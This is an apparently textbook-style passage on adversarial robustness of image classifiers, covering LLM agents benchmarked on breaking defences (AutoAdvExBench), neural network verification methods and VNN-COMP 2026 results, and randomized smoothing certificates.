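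The other approach is to give the task to a language model that can read and write code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) is a benchmark for this. An agent, a language model that can run programs and react to the results, receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures. It may also receive the paper that describes the defence. The agent must return an altered copy of each picture within the budget, and it succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original value.

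The benchmark has 75 defences, of which 51 are real implementations from 46 research papers and 24 are simplified versions from a self-study course. Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and had public code. They could run the code for only 46, mostly because the rest depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

None of the three models that were simply asked to write an attack broke any defence, even with eight attempts at each. Carlini and colleagues therefore divided the task into four stages. The table shows on how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in March 2025, reached each stage.

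| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find adversarial examples with FGSM | 13 |
| Find enough with a multi-step attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, where the agent could not get the defence to run in the required form. Old code was a particular obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents also struggled with the part that requires insight, and never found the right fix when the gradients existed but led in the wrong direction.

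Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

| Agent | Date of score | Real defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

The March paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successes on real defences as 6 in one place and 9 in another, so the 13% is approximate. It is still clear that agents usually broke defences with short, clean code and usually failed on the others.

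These percentages also have a ceiling below 100%. Several of the 51 defences are versions of adversarial training, and many adversarially trained networks keep more than half of their original accuracy under AutoAttack. Against TRADES, one of these defences, the strongest agent lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 57.2%. The benchmark counts this attack as a failure, although it may be close to the best any attacker could do.

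Other failures were real. In the only recorded result on "Ensemble everything everywhere", the attack lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%, although people had shown four months earlier that the defence was weak. The agents also made no progress on a 2021 purification defence based on a model related to diffusion models.

An agent's success may overstate its skill, because some of the defences already had published attacks that the model could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues think this mattered little, because giving an agent the published attack paper did not significantly improve its results. They also caution that some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not prove the best version of the defence is weak.

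The scores are more than a year old, and agents have probably improved. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that agents working without human help had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. This progress may not carry over to image classifiers with unusual defences, where much of the difficulty comes from old code and misleading gradients.

An unreliable agent can still be useful to a tester, because anyone can check the altered images it returns. In the March 2025 tests, each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, which is low enough to justify running an agent on every new defence.

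## Proving robustness by bounding the network's output

The lower bound on true worst-case accuracy comes from a verifier. The tester gives the verifier a network, a picture with its correct class and a perturbation budget, and it returns one of three answers:

1. Proven: no permitted change alters the prediction.
2. Counterexample: the verifier has found a permitted picture that the classifier gets wrong, and returns it.
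3. Timeout: the verifier has run out of time without finding a proof or a counterexample. Some verifiers also give up early and answer "unknown".

Certified accuracy counts only images that the verifier proves robust, so a timeout lowers it as much as a counterexample does. Allowing more time may therefore raise the certified accuracy of the same network.

A network with a single input x is enough to show how the proofs work. The original input is 0 and the budget is 1, so x can be anything from −1 to 1. The correct class always has a logit of 0.6, and its only rival has the logit

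f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The correct class has a logit of 0.6, so the classifier is right as long as f stays below 0.6. f is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its maximum is 0.5, so the right answer is "proven". If the correct class had a logit of 0.4 instead, x = 0.5 would be a counterexample.

Nobody can draw this graph for a network with 3,072 inputs, so a verifier calculates an upper bound, a number that f cannot exceed anywhere in the permitted range. If the bound is below 0.6, the proof is complete. Otherwise, either the property is false or the bound is too loose to prove it.

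### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates a range for every value in the network, one layer at a time.

| Value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 |
| x − 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| f(x) | 0 − 2 · 0.5 = −1 | 1 − 2 · 0 = 1 |

The upper bound is 1, which is too high to prove that f stays below 0.6. It combines the highest value of the first ReLU, which requires x = 1, with the lowest value of the second, which requires x to be at most 0.5. No input meets both conditions, but IBP treats the two ReLUs as if they could vary independently.

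IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, it takes the centre c and half-width r of each input's range, and computes the centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r of each output's range, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. But the ranges widen quickly. If a neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of 1 or −1, and each input is uncertain by ±0.01, the sum is uncertain by ±1. After several layers of an ordinary network, the ranges are usually too wide to prove anything.

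### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

CROWN, a tighter method, keeps track of how each value depends on the input. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range of z. The lower line passes through zero and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. A ReLU is called unstable if the range of z crosses zero, because it may be on or off. If the range doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is stable and needs no approximation, because it either always outputs 0 or always outputs z.

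Both ReLUs in the example are unstable. An upper bound on f needs the upper line for the first ReLU, which f adds, and the lower line for the second, which f subtracts:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its worst case is exactly the value at the original input plus the budget times the absolute weight, as for linear classifiers. This gives 0.5 + α + |0.5 − 2α|.

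| Slope α | Line above f | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5x + 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1.5x + 1.5 | 3 |

CROWN normally sets the slope to 1 if u is larger than the absolute value of l, and to 0 otherwise. The second ReLU's input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so this rule gives a slope of 0 and the upper bound is 1, no better than with intervals.

An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient steps. Raising α from 0 to 0.25 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.75. Beyond that, the bound rises three times as fast as α. The best bound is therefore 0.75, which still isn't below 0.6, and no other choice of lines does better.

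Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can stop optimising at any point. Stopping too soon leaves the bound looser than necessary and makes the network look less robust than it is, whereas stopping an attack too soon makes the network look more robust than it is.

In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last ReLU layer with a line, choosing the upper or lower line by the sign of that ReLU's weight in the formula so far. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only a linear function of the pixel values remains. The lines depend on l and u, the bounds on each ReLU's input, so the verifier first has to compute these bounds in the same way. α-CROWN can optimise the slopes used for these bounds too.

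Other relaxations, such as the one in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), use curved constraints, which can fit more tightly but take more computation. The convolutional networks tested in that paper include one with 166,406 parameters for MNIST and one with about 1.05 million for CIFAR-10, both small for image classifiers.

### Splitting the problem

When one set of lines is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This is called branch and bound:

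1. Calculate a bound for the whole problem. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Pick an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one in which its input is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0.
3. Bound both, and drop any subproblem that is now proven.
4. Keep splitting the remaining ones until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

In the example, the input of the first ReLU is x itself, so splitting that ReLU cuts the range at x = 0. In the left half, both ReLUs output 0, and so does f. In the right half, the first ReLU equals x and needs no approximation, which gives

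f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α

With α = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x. The upper bounds for the two halves are 0 and 0.5, so f stays below 0.6 and the proof is complete. The proof also depends on the optimised slope, because with α = 0 the bound for the right half would still be 1.

| Method | Upper bound on f | Proves that f < 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 | no |
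| CROWN with its usual slope rule | 1 | no |
| α-CROWN | 0.75 | no |
| α-CROWN after a split at x = 0 | 0.5 (exact) | yes |

Splits are harder to use deeper in the network, where the condition that a ReLU's input is at least 0 usually involves thousands of pixel values at once. The verifier can't enforce such a condition by narrowing each pixel's range. β-CROWN instead adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier β, much as the primal-dual attacks used a multiplier for the requirement that the classifier make a mistake.

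Suppose that in the right half of the example, the verifier instead keeps the full range from −1 to 1 and uses a slope of α = 1. The line above f is then 1 − x, which reaches 2 at x = −1, an input that the split has ruled out. Since x is at least 0 in this half, adding βx with any β of at least 0 cannot lower the line there, so the bound stays valid. With β = 1, the sum is 1 everywhere, and the bound falls from 2 to 1. With the better slope of α = 0.5, the line is already flat, and the best β is 0. A verifier adjusts α and β together.

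The program α,β-CROWN combines these methods on a GPU (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). It also uses cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds, and it can split nonlinear functions besides ReLUs. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general program for problems that contain yes-or-no choices.

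### Why unstable ReLUs determine the cost

With k unstable ReLUs, branch and bound may need up to 2^k subproblems. That is about a million for 20 unstable ReLUs and about 1.1 × 10^15 for 50. Solving the latter at a million per second would take more than 35 years. Because verification is NP-complete in general, a better program is unlikely to remove this growth for every network.

A verifier can often prove a subproblem long before it has fixed every ReLU. The example has two unstable ReLUs but needed only one split. Splitting the second ReLU instead would also have worked, because it cuts the range at x = 0.5 and gives an upper bound of 0.5 in both parts. In a larger network, the number of subproblems can depend heavily on which ReLUs the verifier splits first.

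How tight the bounds are also depends heavily on the budget. If x could change by only 0.2 instead of 1, the second ReLU would always output 0, and even interval bounds would give the exact maximum of 0.2. A larger budget widens every range, so more of them cross zero. A deeper network has more ReLUs, and the looseness of its earlier ranges carries over to the later ones.

A verifier can also split the input range. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five, but images have too many inputs to split. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

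### Training networks that are easier to verify

In certified training, developers make proofs easier by including the bounds in the training loss. In the usual IBP version, which *BernBRS* (2026) describes, the loss is the cross-entropy of the worst-case logits over all changes within ε. These logits combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bound for every other class.

In the example, the worst-case logits are 0.6 for the correct class and 1 for the rival, which gives a loss of 0.91. If training lowers the rival's upper bound to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.55. Training can lower that bound by making the network more robust or by tightening the bounds, and it usually does both. It tends to keep the ranges narrow and the ReLUs stable.

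At the start of training, the bounds are often so loose that the loss gives little useful direction, so developers begin with a small ε and increase it. *BernBRS* starts ε at a tenth of its target value. After each pass through the training data, it multiplies ε by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80% and by 0.8 otherwise. It measures that accuracy on the first 2,000 test images, so the test set influences training and the final figures may be slightly too high.

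Pure IBP training restricts the network heavily. A gentler method called MTL-IBP mixes the IBP loss with the loss on attacked pictures:

(1 − w) · (loss under attack) + w · (IBP loss)

An attack usually underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so the mixture falls between the two. In the example, the strongest attack raises the rival's logit to 0.5, for a loss of 0.64. With w = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.67. A small w preserves more of the network's ordinary accuracy but makes its robustness harder to verify.

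The VNN-COMP report gives results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which it describes as state of the art. The tests ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
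|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Raising the CIFAR-10 budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the CNN-7's accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 26 points, to 57%. Adversarial training reduces this accuracy much less. The TRADES network mentioned earlier reached 85.4%, though it also has a different architecture.

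The timeouts make some of these networks hard to rank. At 2/255, the CNN-7's true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0%, if every timeout is unsafe, to 72.6%, if every timeout is safe. For the wide version, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may well be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

Waiting longer would settle some of these cases but would take much more computing time. The 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days of it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), a study of the same kind of network, ran its CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet proofs on a cluster with four Nvidia H100 GPUs in each machine.

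The record at 8/255 is higher than 35.49%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the undisputed state of the art at that budget. These methods limit how fast the logits can change as the image changes, so the correct class's lead determines a distance within which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. In the example, f never changes faster than x does, and the correct class leads by 0.6 at x = 0, which proves the prediction safe for changes smaller than 0.6 but not for the whole budget of 1.

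Recent work at the smaller budgets uses distillation, in which one network learns from another. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses teachers that resist attacks but are hard to verify. It reports gains at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and at 1/255 on TinyImageNet and on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, but training or verification takes noticeably more computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the seven-layer network for both teacher and student. For full-size photographs, testers mostly rely on a different kind of certificate, based on random noise.

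### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, the organisers ran all the verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks, covering image classifiers, aircraft controllers, power grids and other applications.

A program gains 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each incorrect result. It gets nothing for a timeout, and speed within the time limit doesn't matter. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best program gets 100, then add up each program's benchmark scores.

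| Place | Program | Score (out of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

NeuralSAT finished fourth despite 94 incorrect results, because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero. Eighty-six of them were on one sentence-classification benchmark, where it could lose at most 100 of the 2,400 points. The ranking is therefore a weaker measure of trustworthiness than the 150-point penalty for an incorrect result suggests.

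Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. Its score was within 3% of the winner's.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Ordinary attacks seem to be enough to find most counterexamples, while most proofs seem to need more than a single set of bounds.

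The table below gives the results on five vision benchmarks. Each cell lists proofs, counterexamples and unsolved tasks, in that order.

| Benchmark | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 / 33 / 40 | 125 / 33 / 42 | 88 / 31 / 81 | 104 / 33 / 63 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 / 38 / 23 | 139 / 39 / 22 | 75 / 35 / 90 | 100 / 36 / 64 |
| ViT | 200 | 123 / 0 / 77 | 111 / 0 / 89 | 70 / 0 / 130 | 63 / 0 / 137 |
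| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 0 / 2 | 15 / 0 / 3 | 15 / 0 / 3 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 / 11 / 22 | 22 / 11 / 27 | 6 / 10 / 44 | 16 / 4 / 40 |

These counts are not certified accuracies, because the proposers selected the images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify. The last benchmark uses the six MTL-IBP networks above, and 18 of its 60 tasks are ones that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, whereas only 5% of images timed out in the full test. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the first three benchmarks, which may have helped its tool, although the filter removed the tasks that were easiest for the team's own basic method.

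The tasks are also small or restricted in other ways. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The ViT benchmark uses two vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and weigh them against each other. They have two and three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and about 60% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 tasks unsolved in the 100 seconds allowed for each.

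VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and takes full-size ImageNet photographs, but the result doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN could certify it at 4/255 on ordinary test images. Its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. When only a few pixels can change, most ReLUs stay stable, so a very large network can be easier to verify than a small network under an attack that can change many pixels.

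The program ACT reported all 200 ViT tasks as proven, which earned it first place on that benchmark. The proposers had removed every image on which PGD found an adversarial example, and no competitor found one for the remaining images, so a program that always answered "proven" would have received the same score. ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 tasks and gave 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its ViT result needs an independent check.

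Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with known answers into ReLU networks, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-completeness proof. Four programs, including the top two, solved all 100, while SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. The winner's only incorrect result was on this benchmark, which its team had proposed.

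### Rounding errors and proofs

A proof about a network usually treats the network's calculations as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add its numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different logits.

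Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed the requirements by a small tolerance. But this changes the problem. Suppose the property is that f stays below 0.50005, which is true because the maximum of f is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 0.5 would still count as a counterexample. One program could prove the property and another could refute it, and the judges would have to accept both answers.

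Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The submitted input must lie exactly within the permitted range. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on a CPU. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and any program that claimed a proof gets the penalty. If they violate it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but can't be used against a claimed proof.

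In the example, the program that submits x = 0.5 would earn its 10 points, and the program with the proof would avoid a penalty. The rule therefore doesn't settle which program is right in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the reference program also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact result that many verifiers assume. The verdict is repeatable because the reference program is fixed, but it might change if a different reference program were used.

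For certified accuracy, this means that if the correct class wins by a tiny margin, a proof about the exact network may not cover the program that runs. The verifier's own bounds also contain rounding errors and may be slightly too low. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. A simpler precaution is to require a proof that the correct class leads by some small margin, but the tester then has to know how large the errors can be.

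Programming errors are a separate risk. They are harder to detect in proofs than in attacks, because an attack produces a counterexample that is easy to check, whereas a verifier that answers only "proven" gives nothing to check. The organisers' long-term goal is to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

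## Certificates from random noise

Verifiers that calculate bounds have to follow every ReLU in a network, so on large image classifiers their bounds are usually too loose or too slow to compute. Randomized smoothing avoids this by replacing the classifier with a majority vote over the network's predictions on many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The vote comes with a robustness guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the form of the guarantee that most later work uses.

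Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture x, and let f classify the result. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f would choose most often over all possible noise. Let p be the probability of that class. If p is above ½, g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

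Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 0.64.

| Probability p of the top class | Radius R with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

The certificate covers only g, so f may still have adversarial examples very close to x. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the vote in practice, which takes extra computation.

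### Why the answer cannot change

Suppose g labels x "ship" and an attacker moves x by δ. The noisy copies then form a cloud centred on x + δ instead of x. The tester knows only that f labels a share p of the old cloud "ship", and must assume that f's errors lie where they most reduce that share in the new cloud.

Points further along the direction of δ are more common in the new cloud, relative to the old one. The worst possible f therefore makes all its mistakes beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, which makes it a linear classifier. For this f, the probability of "ship" in the new cloud is

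Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The result is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.5 leaves "ship" with a probability of at least 61%, so the vote still goes the right way.

For a linear classifier, R is the true distance to the boundary. The toy classifier from the first section gives the picture (0.6, 0.4) a score of 0.4. Noise with σ = 0.1 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.1 · √10 ≈ 0.316, so about 89.7% of noisy copies keep the label "ship". The formula gives R ≈ 0.126, the same ℓ2 distance found earlier.

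Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from σ and p alone. A particular smoothed classifier may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, consider a base classifier whose input is a single number x, and which answers "frog" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "ship" everywhere else. With σ = 1, the probability of "ship" is about 55% at x = 0 and higher at every other point. The smoothed classifier therefore always answers "ship", even where the base classifier answers "frog", but its certified radius at x = 0 is only 0.12.

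### Estimating p from samples

For a deep network, nobody can calculate p exactly. The usual procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p, which has a probability of at most α of being too high. The usual α is 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise, abstain.

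If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, the bound on p is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. If 900 of 1,000 agree, the bound falls to about 0.867 and the radius to 0.56.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which is below 1.

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p (α = 0.001) | Largest possible radius |
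|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before. To certify a much larger radius, the tester has to raise the noise level σ, which makes the images harder to classify.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the effect over a whole test set is small. If the procedure certifies 49% of 500 pictures at some radius, a correction by Cohen and colleagues gives a lower bound of 48% on the true figure for those pictures, with 99.9% confidence. The sampling error from using only 500 pictures is larger, at about 4 percentage points.

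*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic proofs, argues that even this error rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes far more samples. The second objection seems overstated, because reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the limit for 100,000 samples only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the samples restores it. A one-in-a-million risk is probably smaller than the risk of a programming error in a deterministic verifier.

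A more practical weakness is that a working system can't calculate g exactly either, so it has to vote over a limited number of noisy copies of each picture. Cohen and colleagues' program abstains when the vote is close. With 100 copies of each ImageNet picture, it took 0.15 seconds per picture, was right on 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

An attacker can exploit this without leaving the certified radius. In the example with R = 0.64, a change of length 0.6 could reduce the probability of "ship" to about 53%. The ideal vote would still be right, but 100 copies would usually be too few to confirm the winner, so the program would abstain.

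### Scale and cost

Smoothing scales to ImageNet because it only runs the network forwards. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds regardless of how many ReLUs are unstable or whether the gradients are misleading. Certification time is proportional to the time the network takes to run. One of the ImageNet systems below has 857 million parameters, while the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks in VNN-COMP 2026 had fewer than 4 million.

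Each certificate takes 100,100 queries, about ten times as many as AutoAttack uses on a picture it fails to break. On one GPU, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures this way would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

The base classifier also has to classify very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 from the example. Ordinary networks fail on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones.

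Classifiers can tolerate more noise in larger pictures. If a picture has twice the width and height, a classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. The tester can then double σ without changing p, which doubles R.

### Denoising before classification

Training a special network for each noise level takes a lot of work. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The two networks together form the base classifier f, and the proof applies unchanged.

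Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Their method has the same parts as the diffusion purification defences described earlier, but it also counts the classifier's predictions over thousands of noisy copies of the image to produce a certificate.

A diffusion model takes pictures of the form √c · x + √(1 − c) · noise, where c falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Dividing by √c gives x plus noise with variance (1 − c)/c. The tester therefore finds the diffusion step at which this variance equals σ², scales the noisy picture by √c and runs the denoiser.

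Carlini and colleagues ran the denoiser once per noisy copy, instead of the many steps used to generate images. This is faster, and with the standard random process it also made the classifier more accurate, because repeated steps tend to add realistic details that were not in the original. A more advanced process that adds no fresh randomness did better than a single step. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

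Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 72.3% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained on the full range of levels, compared with 60.1% when the denoiser was trained only at that level.

The table gives their certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The radius 0 column gives accuracy on unaltered pictures.

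| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because, with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, no picture can have a certified radius above 1.6, however robust the classifier is.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

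The next table compares methods on ImageNet. For methods with a fixed noise level σ, it uses the best σ at each radius. The row for other methods gives the highest figure at each radius among several methods that Carlini and colleagues list.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy pictures, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Trained denoiser, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
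| Best of the other methods before the diffusion denoiser | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Noise level chosen per picture, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

The diffusion denoiser improved certified accuracy by 14 points at a radius of 0.5 but was 10 points behind at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results for radii up to 2, but by their own figures an earlier method was slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0. They suspect that the denoiser starts to produce features of the wrong class under heavy noise.

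A CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that extra data is not the main reason for the gain, though it could explain some of it, since the ImageNet classifier had trained on more pictures than the earlier ones. At a radius of 0.5, a classifier that had seen only CIFAR-10 reached 63.8% after some training on denoised pictures, compared with 65.5% for one that had also trained on a larger dataset and 43% for the 2019 network.

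The last row of the ImageNet table comes from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). No single σ works well for both small and large radii, so they choose σ separately for each image. This could break the proof, because an attacker's change to the image might also change σ. They prove that the certificate still holds if σ stays the same throughout the certified radius. To guarantee this, they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their failure probabilities add up.

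The result is one system that works at both small and large radii, but a fixed σ still did better at every radius tested on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.5, for example, Sun and colleagues found that the diffusion denoiser with σ = 0.5 certified 64.4%, compared with 60.6% for the new system. The relative gains of 8.6% to 17.1% they report on ImageNet are over an earlier method that also adapts σ, and that method did better than the new system at a radius of 2.0. Their rerun of the diffusion denoiser also scored lower than the original, which certified 67.8% at the same σ and radius, so differences of a few points between papers are hard to interpret.

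Other recent methods mostly try to make the classifier better at handling noisy or denoised pictures:

- *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) combines denoising and classification in one network. It reports that this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3% on average over the 2022 diffusion denoiser, and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with 85 times less computation.
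- *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to discard training pictures that the denoiser has changed into something else. It claims the lead over other denoised smoothing methods at every radius.
- *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's hardest errors. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.
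- Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, certify a denoising process that adapts to the picture over many steps. They report gains in both ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

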